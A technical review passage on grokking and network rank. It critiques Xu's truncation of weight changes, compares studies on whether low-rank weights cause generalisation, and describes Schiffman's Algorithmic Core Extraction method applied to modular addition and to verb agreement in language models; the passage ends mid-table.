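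The comparison is approximate because some matrices are rectangular. The feed-forward layers are twice as wide as the rest of the network, and a random 128 × 256 matrix needs about 66% of its directions for 90% of its squared size and 93% for 99%. The twelve matrices in two layers are probably four square attention matrices and two rectangular feed-forward matrices per layer. Random matrices in that mix would need about 56% and 82% on average. Xu's weight changes are therefore slightly more concentrated than noise, as they would be if a few large learned directions were added to it.

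In the largest model, 50% of the directions accounted for 90% of the squared size at a weight decay of 1, compared with 44% at 0.1. This would make sense if the learned weights were larger under weak decay and stood out more from the starting noise.

But a match with random matrices doesn't prove that the learned part is low-rank, because the same noise could obscure a small full-rank learned part. The spectrum of ΔW contains little information about the final weights.

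In one run of Xu's study of the bracket-depth task (Dyck), the three largest singular values of a query matrix started at about 1.39, 1.36 and 1.34. By step 20,000, the largest was 1.24 and the second was below 0.001. The final matrix was therefore almost exactly rank one, but the weight change (ΔW) was close to full rank because it had to cancel nearly all of the starting matrix. Xu found that a single direction also came to dominate the query and key matrices in the multi-task arithmetic networks, which truncating ΔW would have hidden.

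### How much noise truncation leaves behind

The rebuilt matrix equals the final matrix minus whatever the truncation of ΔW discarded. If the discarded part is mostly starting noise, the quarter-circle law gives its size. For a 128 × 128 matrix:

| Rank kept | Noise left, relative to the starting matrix | Xu's results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 44% | chance |
| 64 | 33% | 3–87%, depending on weight decay |
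| 80 | 21% | recovery begins in most conditions |
| 100 | 9% | recovery under way |
| 128 | 0% | full accuracy |

The percentages compare the lengths of matrices (the square root of the sum of their squared entries). At rank 64, every square matrix in the body still contains random noise with a third of the length of its starting weights. Xu truncated all the matrices at once, so these errors accumulate from layer to layer.

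This could also explain the effect of weight decay. Networks trained with different weight decays start from random weights of the same size, so truncation leaves about the same amount of noise in each. If stronger decay makes the learned weights smaller, the same noise is larger relative to them and does more damage. Xu instead takes the trend as a sign that strong decay forces the network to use more of each matrix's dimensions. Comparing the sizes of the final weights at each decay setting would help decide between the two explanations.

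*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) trained networks on several tasks with weight decays from 0 to 10, then pruned them. The pruned networks approximated the full ones better as weight decay increased. The tasks and networks differ from Xu's, so this is indirect evidence, but it suggests that strong decay doesn't generally make final weights harder to compress.

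The starting noise also helps explain why trajectory PCA succeeded where SVD failed. The starting weights of the whole network form a single vector in weight space, so one trajectory component can remove most of them from every matrix at once. SVD works on each matrix separately, and it needs all of a matrix's singular components to remove the starting weights because each starting matrix is full-rank. Xu takes this difference as evidence that the algorithm depends on coordinated changes across matrices, but weight decay would produce the same difference on its own because it shrinks all the matrices together.

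### Noise from pruning and scaling

The pruning test has the same problem. Ordinary pruning sets the smallest final weights to zero, but Xu set the smallest *changes* during training to zero, which returns those weights to their random starting values. When Xu kept half of the changes, the other half of the network's weights were therefore at their starting values.

The 99.3% figure also fits this explanation if Xu used PyTorch's default starting weights, which give embedding entries a typical size of 1, compared with about 0.05 in most of the other matrices. The embeddings would then account for most of the squared size of the change, despite being a small part of the network. If the change consisted only of reversed starting weights, the larger half of its entries would hold about 99% of its squared size, compared with about 93% if entries were of similar size throughout the network.

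Scaling the change by 0.95 also brings back some of the starting weights:

$$\theta_{\text{initial}} + 0.95\,(\theta_{\text{final}} - \theta_{\text{initial}}) = 0.95\,\theta_{\text{final}} + 0.05\,\theta_{\text{initial}}$$

Scaling the difference between the trained and starting weights by 0.95, then adding it back to the starting weights, gives 95% of the trained weights plus 5% of the starting weights. Scaling the difference by 1.05 instead gives 105% of the trained weights minus 5% of the starting weights. So neither version is just the trained network with slightly smaller or larger weights.

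This noise may not be enough to reduce accuracy to chance. Truncating to rank 100 leaves more noise in each square matrix, about 9%, yet accuracy was already recovering at that rank. One difference is that Xu kept the final embeddings in the truncation tests on the three-task networks, while the scaling test changed every weight. With PyTorch's defaults, 5% of the starting embeddings would add noise with a typical size of 0.05 to every embedding entry. The trained entries might be no larger than that, because Xu's networks normalise the size of each vector before every layer, so weight decay can shrink the embeddings with little effect on accuracy. A simple control would be to multiply the final weights by 0.95 without adding any starting weights back.

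### The test that would settle it

The decisive experiment is to truncate the final weights themselves, using

$$W_{\text{rebuilt}} = [W_{\text{final}}]_k$$

for every matrix in the body, and then measure accuracy on all three tasks. Neither the three-size study nor the multi-task study reports this test. Xu has published the code for both, and the networks are small enough to retrain cheaply.

In the closest existing result, Mehendale and Chopra truncated the final weights of a one-layer transformer trained on addition with a weight decay of 1. For the embedding, unembedding and feed-forward matrices, about 8–13 directions were enough to keep 99% of the accuracy. Xu's networks might need more directions, because Mehendale and Chopra truncated only one matrix at a time and their network had only one task to learn.

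If a few dozen directions per matrix were enough for Xu's networks as well, the full-rank result would come from the starting weights, and holographic encoding would not be needed to explain it. If accuracy still collapsed at rank 64, Xu would have evidence that the learned solution uses most of each matrix. Running the same test at all five weight decays would also show whether strong decay makes the final weights harder to compress, as Xu proposes, or easier.

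## Do the final weights become low-rank, and does that cause generalisation?

In transformers that grok modular addition, most of the final weight matrices become nearly low-rank. This change happens while test accuracy is rising and continues for some time afterwards. In the best-controlled experiments, forcing a matrix to be low-rank from the start did not make the network generalise sooner, and often delayed or prevented generalisation. Some other networks generalise perfectly with weights that stay close to full rank.

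### The case that falling rank explains grokking

Yunis and colleagues made this case in 2024, and David Yunis restates it in the thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*. They trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition and a 12-layer feed-forward network on MNIST images of handwritten digits. In both, the loss on held-out data dropped just as all the weight matrices began to lose rank. Without weight decay, they generally saw neither grokking nor low-rank weights. When they trained on 90% of the data without weight decay, the network generalised and its rank fell at the same time.

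Their measure is the entropy of the singular values' shares, divided by the largest rank the matrix could have. Unlike Mehendale and Chopra, they don't raise e to the entropy, so large changes in rank look small. Going from 128 equal singular values to 64 lowers the entropy by only 14%. They present the grokking results as curves and don't measure a lag between the two drops.

Effective rank also fell outside grokking, in networks for image classification, image generation, speech recognition and language modelling, and stronger weight decay lowered it further. Networks trained on random labels ended up with higher-rank middle layers than networks trained on the true labels. In the four practical networks, Yunis also discarded the smaller half of the singular values in every matrix except the last layer's simultaneously, and performance stayed close to that of the full network. Xu's grokked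 networks usually did much worse with half the rank, but Xu truncated the weight changes instead of the weights.

Yunis suggests that a network first memorises, and that weight decay then pushes it to generalise by favouring low-rank weights. Zhang, Shen and colleagues, in *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence*, likewise argue that simplification drives grokking. They analysed a 48-layer transformer at steps 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, and found that the complexity of its weights dropped sharply between steps 1,000 and 10,000. Test accuracy was rising in the same interval, and the checkpoints are too far apart to show which change came first.

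### Counting the directions that a network uses

Mehendale and Chopra tested whether falling rank causes grokking or follows it. They trained 30 copies of a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97, and 29 of them grokked. They also trained 15 copies of a feed-forward network with 128 hidden units on the same task, using squared error as the loss.

They counted directions in two ways. The accuracy count is the smallest number of a matrix's top singular directions needed to preserve 99% of test accuracy. The output count is the smallest number needed to keep the network's outputs within 10% of their original values.

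The two can differ because accuracy depends only on which answer scores highest. Suppose the right answer leads by 0.1, and truncating a matrix changes the scores enough to overturn that lead. If more training raises the lead to 0.5, the same truncation does no harm. The accuracy count falls, even though the outputs may depend on as many directions as before. This is what happened in the feed-forward network:

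| Step | Median lead of the right answer | Accuracy count (of 128) | Output count (of 128) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11,000 | 0.025 | 119 | 122 |
| 20,000 | 0.470 | 65 | 122 |
| 100,000 | 0.611 | 89 | 127 |

The output count was 116 for an untrained network and 123 for one that had memorised random labels. The network would seem to have lost nearly half its directions between steps 11,000 and 20,000 if we looked only at the accuracy count. Xu's reconstruction thresholds also depend on accuracy, so a larger lead could lower them in the same way.

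In the transformer, the output count per matrix fell from 27–53, measured 3,000 steps before test accuracy reached 95%, to 11–17 at that point and 9–14 another 3,000 steps later. Mehendale and Chopra call this subspace crystallisation. The final counts fit the rotation algorithm well. The embedding used about four frequencies, which need eight directions, and three of the four matrices measured had accuracy counts between 7.7 and 8.8.

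The next table shows the test accuracy that remained when they kept different sets of directions in one matrix. Each set has as many directions as the average accuracy count for that matrix.

| Matrix | Directions kept | Largest | Smallest | Random subspace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer embedding | 7.7 of 97 | 99.7% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Transformer feed-forward input | 13.0 of 128 | 99.8% | 5.5% | 12.5% |
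| Transformer feed-forward output | 8.7 of 128 | 99.95% | 5.5% | 8.0% |
| Transformer unembedding | 8.8 of 98 | 99.9% | 1.1% | 6.0% |
| Feed-forward network, first layer | 89.1 of 128 | 99.3% | 28.3% | 22.7% |

The random and smallest-direction controls show that the transformer depends specifically on its leading directions. The result is less informative for the feed-forward network because its 89 largest and 89 smallest directions have about 50 in common. The feed-forward network is also sensitive to noise outside its leading 89 directions. When Mehendale and Chopra added noise 30% as large as the hidden layer's input signal, accuracy fell to 71% if the noise was outside those directions and to 92% if it was within them.

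Truncation can also miss features that a network stores along overlapping directions or on curved surfaces, because SVD returns perpendicular directions. If a network still performs the task with only a few singular directions kept, a small subspace is enough for the task, but those directions may not be the parts of the algorithm.

Mehendale and Chopra also transplanted activations between feed-forward networks. They took one network's hidden activations, rotated them to match another network's as closely as possible on the training inputs, and passed them to the second network's output layer. Accuracy was 95.8% with the fitted rotation and 1.0% without it. Activations from an untrained network, a network trained on random labels and a network that had learned multiplication gave at most 1.4%, so the rotation alone doesn't supply the answers. The leading weight directions of different networks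 overlapped no more than random subspaces do, so comparing weight directions can miss a computation that two networks share.

### Which comes first

The 29 transformers all memorised early but grokked at widely different times. The effective rank of the feed-forward input matrix fell fastest about 900 steps after test accuracy reached 95%, however late that happened. The timing of the drop in rank therefore depends on when a network generalises rather than when it memorises.

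Mehendale and Chopra measured this drop from step 4,000 because the decay of the random starting weights had already lowered effective rank to about 60% of its initial value by then.

The later fall began about 1,900 steps before the 95% threshold, when test accuracy averaged 34%, and more than a third of it had happened by the time accuracy reached 95%. The output count of the same matrix had fallen halfway about 860 steps before the threshold, well before effective rank fell fastest. This order would make sense if the network first stops using its surplus directions and weight decay then shrinks them.

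Events within the outputs followed a similar order. The loss from the key frequencies alone had fallen halfway about 2,000 steps before the threshold, so a large part of the general algorithm was already in place. The memorised part was half gone about 1,000 steps before the threshold, around when the output count fell.

Seven transformers memorised but never grokked. Their effective rank fell by 15–23% after step 4,000, compared with 60% in those that grokked. Six of the seven had weaker weight decay, so only one is directly comparable with the networks that grokked. At step 5,000, 75 directions accounted for 99% of the squared size of this network's feed-forward input matrix, compared with an average of 74 in the networks that later grokked. At step 20,000, the figures were 78 and 21.

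The query matrix is a poor indicator of grokking in this transformer, because it had rank four, one direction per head, whether or not the network grokked. On the bracket-depth (Dyck) and command-translation (SCAN) tasks, Xu found that the largest singular value of the query matrix was barely larger than the second when the networks grokked, and that the gap kept growing long afterwards. Xu calls this gap a consequence of grokking on those tasks, but expects it to come before grokking in modular arithmetic.

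Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, also found that generalisation usually came before the compact geometry. They measured how much a network's predictions violate symmetries of the task, for example by giving different answers to a + b and b + a. Networks generalised as the violations fell, whether the task was arithmetic, predicting distances on graphs or comparing attributes such as age and height. Their embeddings usually formed a visible low-dimensional pattern only later. Across 20 runs per task, a threshold on the violations separated most of the solved cases from the unsolved ones.

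That separation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a network that answers every question correctly has to respect the symmetries, so low violation is partly just a consequence of high accuracy. A network could still respect the symmetries and answer wrongly, since multiplication is also commutative and associative. The finding about the order of events doesn't depend on the symmetry explanation, and it agrees with the transformer results.

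### Forcing the rank down

To test for causation, Mehendale and Chopra capped the rank of one matrix throughout training by writing it as a product AB, where A has only r columns. Splitting a matrix in two changes how gradient descent moves it even when r is too large to limit the rank. They therefore compared each cap with a split matrix that had no cap. The transformer results, with five runs per setting, were:

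| Rank allowed | Feed-forward input: runs that grokked | Mean step | Embedding: runs that grokked | Mean step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No cap | 5 | 14,100 | 5 | 18,050 |
| 32 | 5 | 14,350 | 1 | 15,750 |
| 24 | 4 | 16,312 | 4 | 16,312 |
| 16 | 3 | 16,417 | 0 | – |
| 8 | 1 | 12,500 | 0 | – |

The finished solution needs about 13 directions in the feed-forward input matrix and 8 in the embedding, so most of the rank caps were high enough to allow it, but they still made grokking less reliable. The lower mean grokking times at some caps are not evidence of a speed-up, because they exclude runs that failed to grok within 25,000 steps. Five runs per setting is too few for precise comparisons. Capping the embedding's rank at 32 prevented grokking in four of the five runs, while the tighter cap of 24 prevented it in one.

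The feed-forward network shows why the split control matters. It grokked at about step 12,500 with an ordinary first layer, but at about step 1,700 with a split, uncapped one. Caps of 64 and 32 delayed grokking to steps 2,450 and 4,133, and a cap of 16 prevented it. Without the split control, a cap of 32 would seem to make grokking three times faster, because the only comparison would be with the ordinary network.

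The uncapped control is also biased towards low rank. Applying weight decay to A and B separately effectively penalises the nuclear norm of AB (the sum of its singular values), and the transformer's weight decay is strong. The control took longer to grok than the ordinary transformer, which needed 10,500 steps on average.

Mehendale and Chopra conclude that compression is a signature of grokking, not its cause. The experiments with rank caps show that low rank in one matrix is not enough to make grokking happen earlier, but they don't test whether removing the memorised directions during the transition helps accuracy rise. It probably does, because Nanda and colleagues halved the test loss by keeping only the key directions. A direct test would prevent the rank from falling partway through the transition and check whether accuracy still reaches 100%.

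*Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (Li, 2026) reports an apparently opposite result. Ordinary weight decay multiplies a matrix's singular values by the same factor, so their proportions stay the same. Li's low-rank decay subtracts the same amount from each, so the small ones reach zero first. For example, singular values of 4 and 0.2 become 2 and 0.1 if weight decay halves them, but 3.8 and 0 if low-rank decay subtracts 0.2.

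Li tested this in a two-layer transformer that normalises its queries and keys. The overall size of the query and key matrices therefore doesn't affect the output, so shrinking them uniformly can't simplify what they do. When the network was trained on 40% of the addition table, low-rank decay reduced the rank of these matrices from about 35 to 3 within 500 steps, and test accuracy passed 95% within 3,000. With ordinary weight decay, the rank stayed around 25 and accuracy was still below 50%.

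The comparison has several problems. Li applied low-rank decay only to the attention and feed-forward matrices, but applied ordinary weight decay to the embeddings as well. The strongest weight decay in Li's main grid was 0.05, while many grokking experiments use 1, so the baseline may have been too weak. The draft doesn't give a learning rate, but at the common value of 0.001, low-rank decay at the highest strength in that grid could move a matrix by only about 2.5% of its size in 500 steps. Most of the fall in rank would then have had to come from the loss gradient. Li calls the draft preliminary, reports no results across several seeds, and says it doesn't establish a causal link between rank and generalisation.

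Penalties on the nuclear norm have also given mixed results. Hwang and Park found that such a penalty can speed up generalisation, but in Mehendale and Chopra's feed-forward network it delayed grokking from step 12,700 to step 16,200. The delay makes sense because that network's solution uses nearly every direction of the penalised matrix. Pressure towards low rank may help when the solution a network is learning uses few directions, and hurt otherwise.

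Hwang and Park got larger speed-ups by penalising symmetry violations directly, up to a hundredfold in a feed-forward network without weight decay. But the speed-up may come partly from extra information about the test set, because such a penalty can reveal answers. If 3 + 5 is in the training set and the network has to treat 5 + 3 the same way, training on the first effectively gives it the answer to the second. The feed-forward network trained on 80% of the table, and adding the mirror image of every training pair would raise that to about 96%.

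### Rank keeps changing after grokking

*At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) compared the rank of the embedding matrix at grokking, defined as when test accuracy reaches 90%, with its rank after much longer training. Every task except parity was arithmetic modulo 59.

| Network | Effective rank at grokking, relative to its final value |
| --- | --- |
| Feed-forward, total weight size held fixed | 3–5 times |
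| Feed-forward, ordinary weight decay, addition | about 2 times (37 against 18) |
| Feed-forward, ordinary weight decay, parity | about 7 times (23 against 3) |
| Transformer without layer normalisation | 1.3–1.4 times |
| Transformer with layer normalisation | about 3.2 times, from few runs |

Two other rank measures, participation ratio and stable rank, showed the same excess in the feed-forward networks, though smaller. In the transformer, the unembedding and feed-forward output matrices also kept losing rank after grokking.

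Measuring rank too early can miss differences between networks that emerge later. Truong held the total size of the weights fixed at several levels. At two neighbouring levels, the embeddings had nearly the same effective rank at grokking, 46 and 48. After 200,000 steps, the first had fallen only to 42, while the second had fallen to 12. This affects any study that compares rank at grokking across weight-decay settings, although Truong doesn't name one that reached a wrong conclusion as a result.

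Truong disputes the claim by Yunis and colleagues that low rank and generalisation occur at the same time. In the feed-forward networks, the embedding's rank settled 17,000–18,000 steps after grokking, about as long as grokking itself had taken. But both findings can be true of the same run, because Yunis and colleagues describe when the rank starts to fall, whereas Truong measures when 90% of the fall after grokking is complete.

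Layer normalisation, which rescales the vectors between stages of a network, strongly affected when the transformer lost rank. Without it, 87% of the total loss of rank came before grokking, compared with only 25% when it was present. The total includes the early decay of the random starting weights, so a high percentage doesn't mean that the learned solution was already compact. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformer, which has no layer normalisation, the figure for the embedding is a similar 78% when this decay is included. Truong tested whether layer normalisation delays compression by making the network insensitive to the size of its inputs, but a control with only that property compressed early.

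The rank a network reaches after grokking can still change with more training. In one of Truong's feed-forward settings, the rank stayed near 22 after grokking, then fell to about 4 as the total size of the weights doubled. In Mehendale and Chopra's feed-forward network, the effective rank fell late in training entirely because the larger directions grew. The 65 largest grew by 50% between steps 20,000 and 100,000, while the other 63 stayed about the same size. The cause was ε, a small constant that AdamW adds to the gradient's past size before dividing by it. Once the gradients were smaller than ε, AdamW behaved like gradient descent with a learning rate of 100,000.

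In that network, stronger weight decay raised the effective rank of the weights, from 99 with no decay to 117 at a decay of 0.1, because it limited growth in the largest directions. Truong also found that the final rank of feed-forward embeddings rose with weight decay, but Yunis found that stronger weight decay lowered rank in larger networks.

### How far the results conflict

Different formulas for rank account for some of the disagreement. A matrix with singular values 4 and 0.2 has an effective rank of 1.21 by Mehendale and Chopra's formula and 1.02 by Truong's, which squares the singular values first. More important are which matrix the experimenter truncates and what has to survive:

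| Network | Matrix truncated | Directions needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Xu's three-task transformers | weight change ΔW, all body matrices at once | usually well over half |
| Mehendale and Chopra's transformer | final weights, one matrix at a time | 8–13 of about 100–130 |
| Their feed-forward network, squared error | final first layer | 89 of 128 for accuracy, 127 for outputs |
| The same network, cross-entropy loss | final first layer | 48–51 of 128 for accuracy, 70–81 for outputs |

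The loss function explains much of the difference between the last two rows. Squared error requires an output of 1 for the right answer and 0 for every other, a pattern that contains all 48 frequencies equally. Leaving out one frequency changes the outputs by about 14%, which is more than the output count allows. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, mainly rewards a high score for the right answer relative to the others, so the network can omit many frequencies. Both versions generalise, so low-rank weights are not necessary for generalisation.

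Truong argues that Xu's full-rank result is compatible with low effective rank, because a few large directions can dominate a matrix while the small ones still matter. That is possible, but in Mehendale and Chopra's transformer the small directions of the final weights hardly mattered. A simpler explanation for the differing results is that ΔW includes the starting weights.

Settling the real disagreement therefore requires the missing truncation test on the final weights of Xu's multi-task networks. Those networks use layer normalisation, and Truong's results suggest that such networks may do most of their compressing after they grok. A test soon after grokking could show high rank even if a test tens of thousands of steps later would not, so both would be needed.

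## Do separate training runs arrive at the same subspace?

Separate training runs arrive at different subspaces. When Schiffman trained small transformers on the same task from different random starts, each one stored its solution in a subspace of its activations that was nearly perpendicular to the others. The solutions still matched after a change of coordinates, though the match was looser on modular addition because each network used its own set of frequencies.

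### How Algorithmic Core Extraction works

Algorithmic Core Extraction (ACE) looks for directions in one layer's activations that vary between inputs and also affect the output. It has six steps:

1. Run N inputs through the network and record the layer's D activations for each. Subtract the average, and make each result a row of a matrix H.
2. Choose the outputs that matter for the task, such as the logits. For each input, compute the Jacobian, which lists how much each output would change if each activation changed slightly. Stack these lists in a matrix J, which also has D columns.
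3. Take the SVD of HJᵀ, which gives UΣVᵀ.
4. Choose a rank r, and map the first r columns of U back to activation space by multiplying them by Hᵀ. The subspace they span is the candidate core.
5. Run the network with only the core part of each activation vector, then with only the rest. The core is sufficient if the first run preserves accuracy, and necessary if the second brings accuracy down to near chance.
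6. Write the activations in core coordinates z, and fit a matrix A that predicts the next z from the current one. The eigenvalues of A describe the movement.

Step 3 ranks each direction by how much it varies multiplied by how much the output responds to it. Suppose a layer has three independent directions. The first has a spread of 10 but no effect on the output. The second has a spread of 1 and an effect of 2. The third never varies but would have an effect of 10 if it did. Their scores are 0, 2 and 0, so ACE picks the second. PCA would pick the first, and a method that used only gradients would pick the third.

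Schiffman's method for choosing the rank varied between experiments. On the simplest task, the rank was the number of directions that covered 99.9% of the total size in the SVD. For verb agreement in language models, it was the position of a large gap between singular values. In the other experiments, ablations helped set the cutoff but never changed the order of the directions.

### Three networks on a Markov chain

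The first task was to predict a Markov chain, a random sequence in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. The chain used four symbols arranged in a ring. At each step, it repeats the current symbol with probability 0.75 and otherwise moves to the next symbol in the ring. The best possible accuracy is therefore 75%, and random guessing gives 25%.

Schiffman trained three one-layer transformers with 64 activations per position. ACE found a three-dimensional core in each. All three networks were 74.8% accurate, both intact and with only the core, and 24–26% accurate without it.

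The cores from separate training runs overlapped no more than random subspaces would. Their overlap was 0.02–0.04, on a scale where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. Two random three-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional space would overlap by about 3/64, or 0.047.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) gives a different result. It takes two networks' activations on the same inputs and finds the pair of directions, one in each network, along which the activations correlate most, then the next best pair, and so on. If all the correlations are 1, each set of activations is a linear function of the other. For each pair of cores, the first two correlations were 0.999 and the third was between 0.93 and 0.96. Their average was about 0.98, though Schiffman reports it as near 0.99.

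The eigenvalues of the fitted matrices also matched those of the chain:

| | Complex pair | Real eigenvalue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chain | 0.75 ± 0.25i | 0.50 |
| Network 1 | same as the chain | 0.51 |
| Network 2 | same as the chain | 0.49 |
| Network 3 | same as the chain | 0.48 |

The complex pair of eigenvalues describes a plane in which vectors turn by 18° and shrink to 79% of their length at each step. Schiffman left out the chain's eigenvalue of 1 because it reflects only that probabilities add up to 1.

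The training runs here share the same movement inside the core, up to a change of coordinates. If one network's core coordinates are z and another's are Mz for some invertible matrix M, a movement given by the matrix A in the first network is given by MAM⁻¹ in the second, which has the same eigenvalues. The subspace, its axes and the weights that produce it can all differ between runs.

But these eigenvalues are weaker evidence of a shared algorithm than they look, because no network applies the fitted matrix A. Each network just encodes the next symbol when the data supply it. Suppose a core gives each of the four symbols its own point, and the points span three dimensions. The transition probabilities then fix the average next point, so A must have the chain's eigenvalues wherever the points are. The match therefore shows that the core holds the current symbol in a linear form with little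 else mixed in. Random subspaces of the same size and cores from untrained networks failed this test. The size of the core also has a simple explanation, since four points span at most three dimensions after you subtract their average.

### Cores in modular addition

Schiffman also trained three two-layer transformers on addition modulo 53, using half of the 2,809 pairs. All three had grokked by epoch 800, and small cores that passed both ablation tests appeared at about the same time. Schiffman then averaged the core activations for each of the 53 answers and fitted a matrix to map each average to the next answer's average. Before grokking, the matrix's eigenvalues were scattered inside the unit circle. At grokking they moved onto the circle, where each complex pair represents a pure rotation.

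This recovers the rotation part of the Fourier algorithm without specifying any frequencies, although looking for a matrix that adds 1 assumes that the cyclic order of the answers matters. The three networks shared only the general method of adding by rotation. Their frequencies and number of rotational modes differed, whereas the eigenvalues in the Markov test were the same in every run.

The cores kept changing after grokking. At epoch 900, Schiffman split each network into two copies and trained one with weight decay and the other without, up to epoch 20,000. The cores grew from about 15 dimensions to 50 with weight decay but stayed compact without it. Schiffman therefore suggests reducing weight decay soon after grokking to get a network that is easy to analyse.

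Growth here means that more directions must be removed before the network fails. Schiffman defines the core's size as the largest of three counts: the directions that cover 99% of the total size, the fewest that preserve accuracy on their own, and the fewest whose removal brings accuracy below about 4%. At epoch 2,000, ten directions were enough to preserve accuracy, but 18 had to be removed to break the network. With more training, the first number stayed about the same and the second rose greatly, as the networks added spare copies of a computation that already worked.

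The number of modes approached 26, the maximum for a modulus of 53, but this adds little to the finding that the cores grew. If the 53 average points span all 52 dimensions that remain after centring, some matrix moves each point to the next, however the points are arranged. Applying it 53 times returns every point to its start, so its eigenvalues all lie on the unit circle and form exactly 26 pairs. Schiffman counted modes in fits to all the transitions, with none held out, so a core of about 50 dimensions would automatically give a count close to 26. The eigenvalues at grokking are better evidence, because in a 15-dimensional core such a matrix exists only for some arrangements of the 53 points, and Schiffman also tested those fits on held-out transitions.

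Core growth seems to conflict with Mehendale and Chopra's and Truong's results, in which transformers lost rank after grokking. Part of the difference is in the measures, since effective rank depends on the relative sizes of the directions, while Mehendale and Chopra counted how many directions a network needs to keep. A network could concentrate most of its weight in a few directions and still hold weaker copies in others. Schiffman's networks also trained with dropout, which was associated with more frequencies in Nanda and colleagues' experiments. Dropout alone did not make the cores grow, since both copies had it, but the comparison doesn't show whether weight decay would do so without dropout.

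### Why weight decay could favour extra modes

It seems odd that a penalty on large weights should make a solution spread out. Schiffman's explanation is that several weak modes can cost less than one strong mode. Let α_k be the strength of the mode at frequency k, and suppose that the squared size of the weights is the sum of the squared strengths. Each unit of strength adds

$$\psi_k = 1 - \cos(2\pi k/p)$$

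to the margin, the lead of the right answer. The cheapest way to reach a margin δ is to use every mode in proportion to ψ_k, at a cost of δ²/‖ψ‖².

For p = 7, the three modes contribute 0.377, 1.223 and 1.901 to the margin per unit of strength. Reaching a margin of 1 with the third mode alone takes a strength of 1/1.901 = 0.526, which gives a squared penalty of 0.277. Using all three modes, with strengths of 0.072, 0.233 and 0.362, lowers the penalty to 0.190. The penalty is lower because squaring penalises one large strength more than several smaller ones, just as 2² is greater than 1² + 1².

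However, ψ_k measures the right answer's lead over only the two neighbouring answers. With the mixture of three modes, that lead is 1, but the lead over the other four wrong answers is only 0.667. Requiring a lead of 1 over every wrong answer makes the argument much stronger. The optimal solution then uses all three modes equally and has an objective value of 0.245, compared with 7.05 for any single mode.

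The assumption that the weight penalty grows with the square of a mode's strength is less certain. If a mode's strength α is the product of a weight in the embedding and a weight in the output matrix, the minimum penalty is 2α, which grows linearly with strength. The table compares the two assumptions for p = 7.

| The right answer must lead by 1 over | Cost of strength α | Best single mode | All three modes |
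| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| neighbouring answers | α² | 0.277 | 0.190 |
| every wrong answer | α² | 7.05 | 0.245 |
| neighbouring answers | 2α | 1.05 | 1.33 |
| every wrong answer | 2α | 5.31 | 1.71 |

Spreading still has an advantage when the right answer has to score higher than every other answer, but the advantage is about 3 to 1 instead of 29 to 1. It shrinks further if the strength is a product of weights in more than two layers. This may partly explain why Nanda and colleagues' transformers, also trained with strong weight decay, used only three to five frequencies. Schiffman also notes that redundancy helps less when modes are stored in overlapping directions.

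### Predicting when a network groks

Schiffman uses the same idea to predict the delay between memorising and generalising. After memorisation, weight decay ω steadily shrinks the margin m, and training pushes back just enough to keep the training loss near zero. Schiffman assumes that this push is proportional to the weight decay, which gives

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = -\omega m + c\,\omega\,\|\psi\|^2,$$

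where c is a constant and ‖ψ‖² equals 3p/4 for an odd modulus. The margin starts near zero and rises towards a ceiling proportional to p. If the network groks when the margin crosses a fixed threshold, the delay is

$$\tau = -\Omega \log\!\left(1 - \frac{p_{\text{crit}}}{p}\right).$$

Here Ω is a timescale inversely proportional to weight decay. Below the critical modulus p_crit, the ceiling is lower than the threshold and the network never groks.

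Schiffman tested the law on two-layer transformers with seven moduli from 31 to 101 and 12 seeds for each. The best fit had Ω ≈ 3,800 steps and p_crit ≈ 21, with an R² of 0.995. The fitted law gives a delay of about 4,300 steps at p = 31 and 890 at p = 101. Networks with moduli of 11, 13 and 17 did not grok within 50,000 steps, as predicted. In a separate test, the delay scaled as ω^−0.95, close to the predicted ω^−1. One-layer transformers gave similar results, with a p_crit of 23.

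For large moduli, the delay is roughly proportional to 1/p, the relationship given in the paper's abstract. This approximation is poor at the lower end of the tested range. At p = 31, it gives 2,600 steps instead of 4,300.

A larger modulus also means more training data, so Schiffman tested whether the amount of data could explain the result. Some networks learned two to four separate copies of addition modulo 31, and others learned a version in which each number had two or three names. Both changes added training examples without changing the modulus. The delays stayed within about a third of the value the law predicts for p = 31, whereas a law based on the number of examples was off by a factor of two to four.

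These controls rule out the total number of examples as the explanation for the delay, but not the number of different partners each number appears with. That is about p/2 when half of the table is training data, and neither extra copies nor extra names increase it. Power and colleagues found that training on a larger fraction of the table shortens the delay at a fixed modulus, and the law has no explicit term for this. Varying the fraction and the modulus separately would show whether the number of modes or the number of partners sets the delay.

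### Verb agreement and indirect objects in language models

Schiffman applied ACE to six language models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters: three sizes of GPT-2, plus LLaMA-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5. The first task was subject–verb agreement, where a model should score "is" above "are" after a prompt such as "The key to the cabinets". ACE used the combined score of "are" and "were" minus that of "is" and "was" as the output.

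In each model, a single axis in a late layer was enough for subject-verb agreement. Schiffman measured agreement by AUC, the probability that a plural prompt gets a higher plural score than a singular one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 is completely reversed. The intact models had AUCs of 0.81–0.93. Keeping only the axis raised AUC to 0.92–0.997, removing the axis lowered AUC to 0.10–0.24, and reversing each prompt's position along the axis lowered AUC to 0.02–0.09. During text generation, the reversal produced phrases such as "all men is created equal".

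Removing the axis pushed AUC well below chance, though deleting the information about number should only bring it down to chance. This is probably because each prompt contains a second noun of the opposite number. Once the subject's number is gone, a second noun such as "cabinets" can still push the model towards "are". The same influence would explain why AUC rose when only the axis remained.

The models also placed individual prompts at similar positions along their axes, with correlations of 0.92–0.97 within the GPT-2 family and 0.62–0.94 between families. The correlations remained positive after Schiffman removed the effect of the two nouns' grammatical number, so those labels don't fully explain the similarity.

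The second task was indirect object identification. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model has to notice that John appears twice and answer Mary. At the final word, Schiffman found a core of 7–21 dimensions that was sufficient in all six models, and reversing it switched the answer. But the models still did well without it, so it was not necessary. Schiffman then removed cores at two places, the repeated name and the final word:

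| Model | Core at final word | AUC without it | Cores at both places | AUC without them, new prompts |
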